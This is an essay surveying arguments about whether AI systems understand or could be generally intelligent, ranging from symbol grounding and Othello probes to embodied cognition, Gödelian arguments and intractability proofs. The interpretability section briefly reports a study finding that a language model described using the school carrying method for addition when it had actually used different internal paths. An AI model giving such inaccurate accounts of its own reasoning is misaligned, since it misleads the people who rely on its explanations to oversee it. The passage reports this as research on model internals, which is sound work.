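Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, and not just to the people who read its output. He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition consists of other unknown words, so the search leads only to more symbols. Codebreakers can sometimes decipher an unknown language, but they already have a first language and experience of the world.

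Harnad's solution is to connect some of the symbols to the senses. A system would need inner copies of the shapes that things cast on its sensors, which would let it tell one horse from another. It would also need detectors for the features that distinguish horses from animals such as donkeys. The word "horse" could then name whatever those detectors pick out. Once the system had grounded "horse" and "stripes", it could learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and recognise a zebra the first time it saw one.

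Harnad suggested using neural networks to learn the detectors. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad's problem applies only to symbolic AI and that he hoped to solve it, whereas Searle also aimed his argument at neural networks. Searle would presumably treat the detectors' output as more symbols, as he did the output of the robot's camera.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the problem to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people exchange messages through an undersea cable while a very clever octopus listens in. The octopus has never seen the things they talk about, but it learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can take over one side of the conversation. The other person then asks how to build a coconut catapult, or what to do about a bear. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus cannot answer adequately, because it has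 learned only the forms of words and not their meaning.

The argument combines a claim about meaning with a prediction about performance. Bender and Koller define understanding as connecting words with what speakers intend to communicate by them. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) explains that, by this definition, a system that deals only with forms cannot understand. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) finds the argument convincing if meaning is a relation between language and something outside it, but not under every mainstream definition of meaning. It also criticizes other researchers for citing the argument as if it were about how well particular language models perform.

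The prediction about performance has not held up for language models. Even early chatbots trained only on text could give sensible advice about bears, because people have written a great deal about them. This does not show that Bender and Koller were wrong about the octopus, which had only two people's messages to learn from. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) points out that the most capable current systems no longer train on text alone, so they are not a clean test either.

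Text can also carry a surprising amount of the world's structure. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) cites work by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who found that language models represent words for colours and directions in ways that largely match how the colours and directions are related. It also describes a proof by William Merrill and colleagues that a learner could emulate the meanings of some artificial languages from form, given enough information about which expressions are equivalent. In these languages, an expression means the same thing wherever it occurs, but in natural languages its meaning can depend on context. "It's cold in here" can be a remark about the weather or a request to close the window, and a transcript may not show which the speaker intended.

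### What is inside the networks

A system that reproduces the structure of the world to predict text differs from one that only matches surface patterns. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues showed how to look for the difference. They trained a small network, of the same general type as a language model, on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip lines of their opponent's discs. They didn't give the network the rules or tell it that there was a board, but its predicted moves were almost always legal. It did nearly as well on games that began with an opening they had left out of the training data, so it had not simply memorised games.

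The researchers trained a second network, called a probe, to test whether the first network kept track of the board. The probe used the first network's internal states to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. They trained it on games with known positions and tested it on new games. The best probes were wrong about fewer than 2 percent of squares. Probes did much worse on a network with random weights, so the information came from the first network's training.

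A probe might find information the network never uses, so the researchers altered the inner states until the probe's reading changed, for example from a black disc to a white one. The network then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have led to that position. The inner board therefore affects the network's predictions.

Later work makes the network's grasp of the game look less complete. In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues retrained Othello networks to output the whole board, and found that the boards were often wrong but allowed the same next moves as the real ones. They also trained a network on the paths of simulated planets until it predicted orbits very accurately. When they trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravitation. The laws that best fitted them made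 no physical sense and varied with the sample of data.

Those networks were small and specialised, but researchers have found a similar mixture in large language models. In 2025, a team at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model first represented Texas and then Austin. When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with the one for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. The model also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so it used a two-step inference and a shortcut at the same time.

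The same model added 36 and 59 along two paths. One estimated the size of the answer and the other worked out that it ended in 5, which together gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which it had not used. The 2026 experiments by McCoy and colleagues give further evidence of usable inner structure, since most of their edits to a model's representations changed its answers as predicted.

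The same model can therefore be described as having a "world model" and as using a "collection of shortcuts". The model's way of adding differs from the school method, but it works for sums the model has never seen. It is more useful to ask how wide a range of cases a method works for than to choose between the two descriptions. The planet network's method worked for orbits like those in its training data, whereas Newton's law also covers a falling apple.

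None of these findings would change Searle's mind. Researchers probe a network by reading numbers and edit it by changing them, so the experiments don't refute his claim that programs are formal, and he could describe any further structure they find as more symbols. He could also carry out the Othello network's calculations by hand, including its inner board, without knowing that they had anything to do with a game.

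The findings matter more to someone who thinks content comes from causes. The Othello network has an inner state that normally matches a disc on the board, guides its moves, and can be wrong when researchers tamper with it. That comes close to representing the disc. But Othello is an unusually easy case, because the list of moves completely determines the board, whereas no list of sentences can fully specify what a hamburger is like. The experiments give some reason to think that form might produce content, but they don't show that a language model's words mean to it what they mean to people.

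## Whether intelligence needs a body, a life or continuous dynamics

Searle argued that understanding depends on causal powers of the brain that a program lacks, but he did not say what those powers are. Other critics are more specific. They think the information-processing view leaves out the body, the surroundings, the continuous flow of time, or the fact that every thinking creature so far has been alive. People often group these critics under the label "embodied cognition", but the critics deny different things. Some reject only the claim that thinking uses symbols, some reject representations or any kind of computation, and some say only that the brain does not produce intelligence by itself. Someone who thinks the brain needs help from a body can still expect general AI, because engineers can give a computer a body.

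### The steam-engine governor

A steam engine that drives factory machinery should turn at a constant speed, but it slows down when workers connect more machines to it and speeds up when they disconnect them. A programmer might solve this with a loop: measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to move the steam valve, move it, and start again. In the late eighteenth century James Watt solved it without a program, by using a device called a centrifugal governor. The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor famous among cognitive scientists in his 1995 article *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?*

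The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each of which has a heavy ball at its end. When the spindle turns faster, the balls swing outward and upward. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve, so that rising arms let in less steam and falling arms let in more. Van Gelder describes the arms with this equation:

acceleration of θ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r × (rate of change of θ)

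θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω is the speed of the engine, n is the gearing between the engine and the spindle, g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms, and r is a friction constant. The spin pushes the arms outward, gravity pulls them down, and friction keeps them from swinging up and down forever.

The arms come to rest at the angle where the push and the pull cancel, given by cos θ = g / (l n²ω²). If the arms are 20 centimetres long and the spindle turns at the same speed as the engine, they settle at about 60 degrees at 95 revolutions per minute. If a heavier load slows the engine to 85, the arms drop toward 52 degrees, which opens the valve and speeds the engine up. If the engine reaches 105, they rise toward 66 degrees and the valve starts to close.

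The governor does not work in a sequence of steps. The engine's speed and the angle of the arms continuously affect each other. Van Gelder suggested that the mind might be more like the governor than like a Turing machine. He also denied that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. He argued that being correlated with the speed is not enough to represent it, and that the two are not well correlated while the speed is changing, because the arms take time to move.

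The delay is a weak objection, because representations can be wrong. A slow thermometer still represents the temperature when it is a minute out of date. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) reviews similar replies by the philosopher William Bechtel and suggests that people resist calling the angle a representation because the governor's parts all act on each other by force. But the parts of a computer also affect each other physically.

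In *When does a control system compute?*, Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026) argue that the governor computes too. On their account, a physical system computes when something uses it to find the result of an abstract calculation. The governor's arms raise and lower a collar on the spindle, and on this account the collar's height represents the engine's speed. Van Gelder had proposed that a system contains representations only if describing it that way helps explain it. Horsman and colleagues reply that describing the governor that way does help, because it explains why engineers designed the linkage as they did.

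They are probably right that the governor is a poor counterexample to the claim that brains compute. But their account makes that claim less interesting, because it counts every control system as computing, including a driver who turns a heater knob when the car gets cold. It also requires a computation to have a user. The governor's user is the engine, which stands in for the engineer who designed it. Brains have no designer, so the argument does not apply to them without more work, although Horsman and colleagues think a bacterium can be its own user.

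However computation is defined, the governor can respond only to the engine it is attached to, while a mind such as Watt's can think about an engine that nobody has built yet. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) distinguishes between being a model of something and having one. An observer can treat the governor as a model of its surroundings, but a brain may have a model that it can use to imagine things that are not happening.

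Eliasmith (1997) says in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind* that van Gelder uses "computational" only for systems that manipulate symbols, although researchers who study neural networks also regard the brain as a kind of computer. Van Gelder counted neural networks as dynamical systems, and later accepted that a dynamical system can compute without being a digital computer. His argument therefore challenges the classical version of the computational theory much more than the connectionist version.

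A digital computer can simulate the governor by applying the equation repeatedly, in tiny time steps. Van Gelder points out that this does not make the governor a computer, since computers can also calculate the paths of planets, which are not computers. But a simulation connected to a speed sensor and a motor that moves the valve can regulate a real engine if it runs fast enough.

The dynamical view suggests that machines that work in separate steps will be bad at tasks that depend on exact timing, such as juggling. Fast sensors and controllers could make up most of the difference in a robot, and analog hardware might do so more directly. In *Theories of structure versus theories of change*, her reply to van Gelder, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that making computation analog was beside the point, and that researchers need to understand how information-processing structures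 can arise within complex dynamical systems.

Large language models are very unlike the governor. They produce text one piece at a time, and pausing the computer for an hour between two pieces would not change the text. Since they can write code and prove theorems, these abilities do not require continuous dynamics, but this doesn't show whether juggling does.

### Catching a fly ball

A baseball outfielder might catch a high ball by estimating its speed and angle as it leaves the bat, working out where it will land, and running there. In 1968 Seville Chapman proposed a much simpler method, which uses only how the ball looks to the fielder.

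Imagine an upright screen in front of the fielder's eyes. *Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics* gives the height of the ball's image on the screen as

h = height of the ball above the fielder's eyes / horizontal distance between the ball and the fielder

Suppose a ball leaves the bat at eye level, rising at 20 metres per second and travelling forward at 20 metres per second. Without air resistance, and with gravity rounded to 10 metres per second squared, it comes back to eye level after 4 seconds, 80 metres away. Fielders who stand still at different distances see the following:

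| Distance from the bat | h after 1 second | h after 2 seconds | h after 3 seconds | Image | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 metres | 0.30 | 0.67 | 1.50 | speeds up | goes over the fielder |
| 80 metres | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | rises steadily | reaches the fielder |
| 90 metres | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.50 | slows down | lands in front |

The fielder can therefore run backward if the image is speeding up and forward if it is slowing down. *Base on balls for the Chapman strategy* explains that a fielder who keeps the image moving at a constant speed will arrive just in time to make the catch, without working out where the ball will land. In 1995, Michael McBeath and his colleagues proposed a related rule for balls heading to one side, which is to run so that the ball seems to travel in a straight line.

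Wilson and Golonka (2013), in *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is*, use these rules to argue that people do not need an inner simulation of the ball. They follow the psychologist James Gibson, who held that perception gives people direct access to what they need to act. They argue that a fielder who had calculated the landing place should run straight to it, but fielders usually follow a curved path or keep changing speed. The ball also looks so small from the outfield that slight errors in the first estimate would ruin the calculation. But a fielder who keeps watching the ball can correct errors while running.

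Epstein goes further in *The empty brain* (2016), describing McBeath's rule as "completely free of computations, representations and algorithms". This does not follow from the evidence. A fielder using Chapman's rule compares the speed of the ball's image with its speed a moment earlier and adjusts their running according to the difference. A robot with a camera and wheels could follow it too, so the rule is medium-independent in Piccinini and Scarantino's sense. The evidence counts against a detailed simulation of the ball's flight, but the fielder may well be doing a simpler computation. *Computational elements of natural vision* describes a model that treats catching as a problem in optimal control, a branch of mathematics about choosing the best action as new observations arrive.

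More recent evidence suggests that fielders may predict after all. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, had people in virtual-reality headsets run to intercept a ball that started 40 metres away, and analysed results from 11 of them. In some trials, gravity was 10 percent stronger or weaker than on Earth. Under stronger gravity, the runners tended to move away from the ball, as if they expected it to stay in the air longer than it did. A rule that uses only the image should have brought them forward.

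Aguado and López-Moliner could explain this with a model that predicts the flight. At the start, its formula for the time remaining is

time remaining = 2 × width of the ball × rate at which its angle above eye level rises / (gravity × apparent size of the ball)

The apparent size is the angle the ball takes up in the runner's view. The model fitted the runners' paths best when its value for gravity was a weighted average of Earth's gravity and the simulated gravity, with weights of about 19 and 81 percent. It also produced slightly curved paths, because the simulated runner judges sideways distance better than depth. If prediction can produce curved paths, Wilson and Golonka cannot rule it out on the grounds that real fielders don't run in straight lines.

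The experiment is limited because the balls came down only 3 metres from where people started, and under normal gravity the two accounts predict nearly the same paths. Aguado and López-Moliner themselves lean toward the view that the brain need not contain a representation of gravity. But the simple rules also seem incomplete in ordinary conditions. Wilson and Golonka say that fielders can tell a ball is out of reach if its image still accelerates when they are running at full speed. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) found in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* that people do not judge this by trying to cancel the acceleration.

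Epstein's other main example is a student who has seen thousands of dollar bills but draws a very poor one from memory. He concludes that she has no representation of a dollar bill in her brain, and that seeing the bills only changed her brain in a way that lets her partly relive the experience. But a change that lets someone draw a rough dollar bill sounds very much like a rough representation of one. Freethought Blogs' *Yes, Your Brain Certainly Is a Computer* (2016) adds that artificial neural networks also spread what they have learned over many places, so the lack of a neat copy in the brain doesn't show that it isn't computing.

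Epstein calls it a "reasonable premise" that all computers can behave intelligently. He objects only to the inference that people must therefore be information processors too. He attacks Premise 1, but his argument does not affect Premise 2 if intelligence means performance.

Wilson and Golonka's examples from robotics are better evidence that the brain does not do everything. Some walking machines with no motors or control program reproduce the human gait because of how their parts fit together. In one experiment, small robots had a single rule, to turn away from obstacles. The experimenters had switched off the front sensors, so a robot that met a block head-on pushed it along until it sensed something at its side and turned. The scattered blocks ended up in heaps, although no robot was programmed to make them.

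On this view, a machine without a body will lack skills that depend on constant contact with the world. A robot body could supply that contact, but switching a computer's chips from digital to analog would not. A language model can explain Chapman's rule and write the program for a robot that follows it, but it cannot catch a ball by itself. This limitation matters a lot for playing in the outfield but not much for doing mathematics.

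### Dreyfus on skill and relevance

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI in the 1960s, when nearly all of it was symbolic. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he argued that everyday intelligence does not consist of facts and rules, so nobody could program it by writing them down. He and his brother Stuart, an engineer, later studied how people acquire skills. They argued that beginners follow rules, such as changing gear when the car reaches a certain speed, but experts simply see what to do. The brothers had the chess master Julio Kaplan play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second. Kaplan still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master.

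The experiment suggests that good chess does not always require deliberate reasoning. But Kaplan's brain could still have been computing without his being aware of it. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind trained a neural network to play fast chess at grandmaster level without looking ahead through possible moves, which is at least superficially similar to what the Dreyfus brothers described.

Dreyfus's argument about relevance is harder to answer. He illustrates it with betting on a horse race. A program could do fairly well using each horse's age, past results and jockey. But sometimes it matters that a horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A programmer cannot list every such fact in advance, and a program that checked every fact it had stored would never finish. If the programmer adds rules about which facts are relevant in which situations,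 the program has to recognise the situation, which already requires knowing which facts are relevant.

Dreyfus thought people escape this circle because their bodies, needs and upbringing make some things stand out to them from the start. In his view, this background is not a set of beliefs that someone could write down. He did not deny that the brain is a mechanism, and in later work he favoured the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's account of it as a dynamical system.

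He also had doubts about neural networks. By the early 1990s he accepted that they avoided some problems with rules, but he thought a network would generalise as people do only if it had human needs and emotions and a body much like a human one. On this view, a machine without such a body will lack a sense of what is relevant, and neither an ordinary robot body nor analog hardware would be enough to supply it.

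Language models are strong evidence against that prediction. They have no bodies, but they can usually tell what matters in an ordinary question, and can explain why a quarrel between a jockey and an owner might affect a bet. They learned this without anyone giving them rules about relevance. Dreyfus seems to have been right that his opponents' method would fail, but too pessimistic about what another method could achieve without a body.

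Someone who agrees with Dreyfus could reply that the models get their sense of relevance from human writers, who have bodies and have already picked out what is worth mentioning. This is probably true, but a model that learned to judge relevance from people can still judge it. If the reply is right, models trained on text should be weakest in situations where people rarely write down what they notice, such as how a screw feels just before its thread gives way.

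### Enactivism and the claim that minds must be alive

Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced the enactive approach in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), and Thompson developed it in *Mind in Life* (2007). The approach starts from how living things maintain themselves. A cell's chemistry builds the membrane that holds that chemistry together. If this process stops, the cell falls apart, so some things in its surroundings are good for it and others are bad. For example, sugar is a nutrient only because there are organisms, such as bacteria, that can live on it. Thompson calls it "sense-making" when a creature deals with the world in terms of what matters to it, and he regards this as the basic form of cognition.

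Enactivists therefore deny more than van Gelder does. They reject the idea that thinking is processing representations of a world already divided into meaningful things, and they hold that a mind involves the whole organism and its surroundings. A digital computer has nothing at stake in the symbols it processes. A robot that returns to its charger when its battery runs low comes a little closer to having something at stake, but it does not build or repair its own parts. A computer made of analog components wouldn't either. A machine would probably have to be a kind of artificial organism to have a mind in Thompson's sense.

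The enactivist account may explain what it takes to have purposes of one's own, but it is less convincing as an account of the ability to solve problems. A chess program can beat people without caring whether it wins, and a language model can find the error in a proof without having anything to lose, so having something at stake does not seem necessary for this kind of work. Enactivists can still argue that machines depend on people to decide which problems are worth solving.

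Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, also take simple organisms seriously but draw a different conclusion. They treat cognition as a capacity to sense, process and act on information, which cells, brains and artificial agents can all have to varying degrees. One example is a slime mould, a large single-celled organism that can connect pieces of food in a maze by efficient routes. They say the solution comes from the way the mould grows and the walls an experimenter has put in its way, not from the mould representing the problem and working out the answer internally. Solé and colleagues can accept much of what enactivists say about such organisms without making life a requirement for cognition. Their definition is very broad, however, and they acknowledge the criticism that such definitions can trivialise cognition.

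In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025) and the essay *The Mythology of Conscious AI* (2026), the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a narrower claim, that consciousness probably depends on being alive. This is close to Bishop and Nasuto's view. Searle coined "biological naturalism" for his own view, but Seth says much more about which biological processes might matter. In his account, the brain constantly predicts the causes of its sensory signals, including those from inside the body. It does this mainly to keep the body alive, by regulating things like temperature and blood pressure. He thinks the most basic experiences are of being a living body, and that they are closely tied to this regulation, which extends down to the chemistry of single cells.

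He also argues that what a brain does can't be separated from what it is made of as cleanly as a program can from a computer. If so, there may be no program to copy from a brain to a chip. This is a reason to doubt that computation is enough for consciousness, but it doesn't prove that it isn't, because the brain activity that matters for consciousness might still be medium-independent.

Seth distinguishes intelligence from consciousness, and thinks people too readily assume that the two go together because they do in humans. His view therefore allows for intelligent machines. He expects that current kinds of AI will not be conscious however capable they become, although he considers artificial consciousness more plausible in machines that are more like brains or living things. On his view, putting a language model in an ordinary robot would do little to make it conscious, because the robot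 would have a body but no metabolism. The abilities of today's models are no evidence against Seth, who would expect a machine to be able to write well about hunger without ever having felt it.

### Brains as a different kind of computer

In *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness* (2025), the neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru take a middle position they call biological computationalism. They agree that brains compute, but argue that the computation is inseparable from the material that carries it out.

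Milinkovic and Aru describe three ways in which brains differ from digital computers. A brain combines separate events, such as the firing of a nerve cell, with voltages and chemical concentrations that change continuously, and each affects the other. It also can't be cleanly divided into levels. A programmer can ignore the transistors, but in a brain a change in the channels that let charged particles into a cell can alter the activity of a whole network, which in turn affects the channels. Finally, the brain must run on very little energy, and they think this limit shapes how it computes as well as how fast.

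Computation is usually defined so that a system's material makes no difference to which computation it performs, so Milinkovic and Aru are using the word in a broader sense. But their claim is about more than wording, because if they are right, Marr's levels, which let researchers study the procedure separately from the hardware, work much better for a cash register than for a brain.

Milinkovic and Aru mainly discuss consciousness, and they doubt that any program could produce it on ordinary digital hardware. A robot with the same chips would have the same problem. Analog hardware could provide continuous changes, and some experimental chips already combine these with brief pulses like those of nerve cells. Such a chip would still need levels as closely connected as the brain's, and a similar dependence on energy. Milinkovic and Aru don't insist on living cells, and they leave open whether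 engineers could build something suitable from other materials.

It is much less clear that intelligence needs any of this. Language models do a great deal of intellectual work, and they run on chips whose designers worked hard to keep the hardware and the software separate. They use far more energy than a brain, which runs on about 20 watts, but that only makes them less efficient. Biological computationalism is a bigger problem for Chalmers's argument that people could create AI by simulating a brain. If the levels are inseparable, a simulation might have to include the chemistry of every cell, which would take far more computing power than simulating only nerve cells switching on and off. The developers of language models don't face this difficulty, because they are not trying to copy a brain.

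## Arguments that no computer could be generally intelligent

Many critics who stress bodies and life allow that a machine might match human performance, but others have tried to prove that it could not. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argue from mathematical logic that no computer can do everything a human mathematician can. Landgrebe and Smith argue from the nature of living things that no computer can be intelligent at all. Both arguments are against the possibility claim. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that claim, but say they have proved that machine learning cannot produce a human-like system in any feasible amount of time, which would refute the path claim.

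### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

A formal system is a set of axioms together with rules of inference so exact that a computer can check whether a proof follows them. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that for any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, there is a true statement about whole numbers that F cannot prove.

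Gödel found a way to code statements and proofs as numbers, so that a statement about numbers can also describe what F proves. He then constructed a statement, G, that amounts to "F does not prove G". The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Suppose F proves G. With proofs coded as numbers, checking one is a matter of arithmetic, so F can also prove that a proof of G exists.
2. But G is the claim that no such proof exists. F has then proved both G and its negation, so F is inconsistent.
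3. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G. That is exactly what G claims, so G is true.

Lucas argued in 1961 that this result separates minds from machines, and Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. Suppose a computer could match a human mathematician. Everything it could prove would follow from some formal system F, because a program, like a formal system, is a set of exact rules, so the computer could never prove G. But a mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true, so the mathematician can do something the computer can't. The same argument works against any program, so no program can match the mathematician.

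The weak point is the claim that the mathematician can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can normally prove that conditional statement too. The mathematician therefore has an advantage over the computer only if they know that F is consistent. It may be reasonable to claim this knowledge for a simple system, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic. But here F has to cover everything the mathematician could ever prove, so they would have to know that all of their own mathematical reasoning, written out as a formal system, is free of contradictions.

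Nobody has written out such a system, and mathematicians have been wrong about much simpler ones. In 1902 Bertrand Russell told Gottlob Frege that he had found a contradiction in the axioms from which Frege hoped to derive arithmetic. If F contains a hidden contradiction, it can prove every statement, including G, which makes G false. A mathematician who thought they could see that G was true would then be wrong. Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct their errors, so what matters is what they would accept after careful checking. This makes it more plausible that human mathematics is consistent, but Frege was careful too and still missed the contradiction in his axioms.

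Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, give a modern version of the argument that makes this assumption explicit. They consider an AI system, A, that examines computer programs and either says whether they always finish running or answers "don't know". They then describe what they call a Gödel program. Its input is a program P and a transcript of A's work on P, and it does the following:

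1. It checks that the transcript is genuine. If it isn't, or if A did not conclude that P always finishes, the Gödel program stops.
2. If A did conclude that P always finishes, the Gödel program runs P on the same input and then gives a different output from P's.

If A never makes a false claim, the Gödel program always finishes, because it runs only programs that A has correctly approved. But A can never approve the Gödel program. If A did, someone could give the Gödel program a copy of itself and the transcript of that approval, and the program's output would then have to differ from itself, which is impossible.

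Anyone who assumes that A is always right can therefore prove in a few lines something that A can never output. Panigrahy and Sharan call this assumption trust. They conclude that a system cannot be accurate, trusted and able to solve every problem that people can provably solve, all at once. Their theorem is valid but, as they acknowledge, much weaker than what Lucas and Penrose wanted. Without trust, a person can prove only that if A is accurate, the Gödel program always finishes, and A could prove this too. The theorem also does not apply to a machine that sometimes makes mistakes, as people do.

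People may have the same kind of gap. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley pointed out in 1962 that Lucas could not consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", although everyone else can see that it is true. Nobody would conclude that Lucas was less intelligent than his readers. Turing had made a similar point in 1950, when he observed that no one had proved that the human intellect is free of the limits Gödel's theorem places on machines.

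In 2026 AI systems proved several famous theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which makes it hard to maintain that computers can't do creative mathematics. These results don't refute Lucas and Penrose's logical argument, because a system can prove any number of famous theorems and still be unable to prove its own G. The argument fails instead because it assumes that mathematicians know they are consistent. Even if it succeeded, it would show only that each machine can't prove some statements that people can recognise as true. The machine could still do nearly all the mathematics that people care about.

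### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith think computers cannot have even the intelligence of a crow or a rabbit. They take their definition of intelligence from the 1920s work of the philosopher Max Scheler. By this definition, an intelligent organism can deal with a new situation by suddenly doing something that suits its goals, without training or trial and error. Human intelligence adds language and abstract thought, which let people plan and build things like submarines.

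Their argument has three premises:

1. Organisms, including their brains, are complex systems.
2. Nobody can make a mathematical model that captures more of a complex system's behaviour than its repeating patterns, such as the cycle of sleeping and waking.
3. Every AI system is an algorithm, and every algorithm is a piece of mathematics.

They conclude that no AI system will ever be intelligent in the sense in which people and animals are. They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", such as a toaster or the solar system, whose behaviour people can predict from logic and the laws of physics. Complex systems have seven properties that they think make prediction impossible:

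| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | New elements and new interactions can appear at any time | A speaker coins a word |
| Irregularity | The system's behaviour fits no equations, and experimenters cannot reproduce it | The stock market |
| Overlapping forces | Several influences act at once and may affect one another | A host offers a chocolate éclair to a guest who wants to lose weight |
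| Non-ergodicity | Over a long period, the system does not spread its time evenly over its possible states, so averages are a poor guide | Organisms, in contrast to gas in a sealed container |
| Drivenness | A flow of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium | An animal lives on the energy in its food |
| Dependence on context | The system behaves differently in different surroundings | A person's behaviour depends on the company |
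| Chaos | Nobody can measure the starting conditions exactly enough to predict what happens | The neurons in a brain |

These properties make it difficult to predict what a particular brain will do, but not all of them distinguish brains from algorithms. For example, a single line of code can produce chaos by repeatedly replacing a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). If x starts at 0.3, it is about 0.04 after ten steps. If it starts at 0.301, it is about 0.62. Someone who could measure the starting number only to two decimal places could not predict the tenth result, even though the process is an algorithm.

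The second premise is also stronger than the evidence for it. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) examines the longer version of the argument in Landgrebe and Smith's book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. When they say that nobody can model complex systems, he points out, they might mean either that nobody knows how to do it with existing mathematics or that no mathematics could ever do it. Their conclusion requires the stronger claim, but their evidence mostly concerns existing methods.

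Landgrebe and Smith reply that success would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus, and that leading physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, ruled out such a revolution. This is an appeal to authority, and Rapaport points out that Landgrebe and Smith offer no impossibility proof like Turing's. Turing assumed that an algorithm could decide for every program whether it will stop, and derived a contradiction. Rapaport also notes that a textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith cite calls such systems "algorithmic" and rejects the idea that they are incomprehensible.

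Even if nobody could ever model a brain accurately, that would rule out intelligent machines only if copying a brain were the only way to make an intelligent machine. The book includes this premise, saying that engineers would have to create a software emulation of the human "neurocognitive system". Rapaport replies by separating emulation from simulation. In his terms, a program emulates a person's behaviour if it produces the behaviour in the same way, and simulates it if it produces the same results in any way. Many AI researchers aim only for simulation, and they don't need to match any particular person, just to get within the range of human ability.

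The argument also confuses predicting behaviour with producing behaviour of the same kind. Meteorologists can't say whether it will rain in Paris a year from today, but a computer model can generate a realistic year of Parisian weather. Similarly, a machine can answer a question well without predicting the exact words a person would use. Landgrebe and Smith warn that any approximate model of a complex system will "deviate exponentially from reality". That would be a serious problem for predicting what a particular brain will do next week, but it matters much less for building a machine that reasons well. A slightly inaccurate copy of a mathematician might soon be thinking about a different problem from the original and still be a good mathematician.

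Landgrebe and Smith admit that machine translation works, and say this is because its inventors found a logic system that approximates part of what the human language system produces. But if an approximation can be good enough for translation, they need to explain why it can't be good enough for other intellectual work. In their book they claimed that it was impossible even to begin collecting the data for a neural network that could respond appropriately in any conversation. Developers have since collected enough text to train language models that respond appropriately in most conversations.

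Landgrebe and Smith's best reply is that approximations fail in unfamiliar circumstances. The world is a complex system, so a machine acting in it will eventually meet a situation unlike anything in its training. But people act in the same world with incomplete knowledge, and they make mistakes too. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, which is more than anyone asks of a human driver. We need experiments to find out how well a machine handles new situations, because we can't infer this from how hard brains are to model.

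### The Ingenia theorem

In their proof, van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method. They argue that her task is not "tractable". A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input, such as n² for an input of n symbols. If the number of steps grows like 2ⁿ, it soon becomes too large to carry out. For n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits.

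Van Rooij and colleagues call Dr. Ingenia's problem AI-by-Learning. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution, which is a rule that fixes how likely each example is. Each example pairs a situation, written as a string of 0s and 1s, with something a person might do in it. She has to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that picks human-like behaviours more often than chance. In symbols, the program A must satisfy

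probability that A's behaviour is human-like ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

|B| is the number of possible behaviours, |Bₛ| is the number that would be human-like in situation s, and n is the length of the description of the situation. The margin ε(n) may be very small, as long as it does not shrink faster than every fixed power of 1/n. For example, if 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like in each situation, random choice succeeds 1 percent of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², a program that succeeds 1.01 percent of the time would be good enough. Dr. Ingenia's method is even allowed to fail on most attempts.

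To show that this easy-looking task is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Here each example pairs a string of n digits with a single digit, 0 or 1, and the solver knows in advance that one of two cases holds. Either some short and efficient program always gives the right digit, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. More exactly, in the second case every short program is right with probability at most

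1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ))

where δ is a constant between 0 and 1. If n is 100 and δ is 0.5, this is about 0.501. The solver has to say which case holds. It sounds easy to tell perfection from guesswork, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is intractable, given standard assumptions that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

The rest of the proof is a reduction, which means showing that a fast method for one problem would give a fast method for another:

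1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the single digits as behaviours.
3. Run the method many times, and test each program it produces on new examples.
4. If the best program does noticeably better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. If not, answer that none does.

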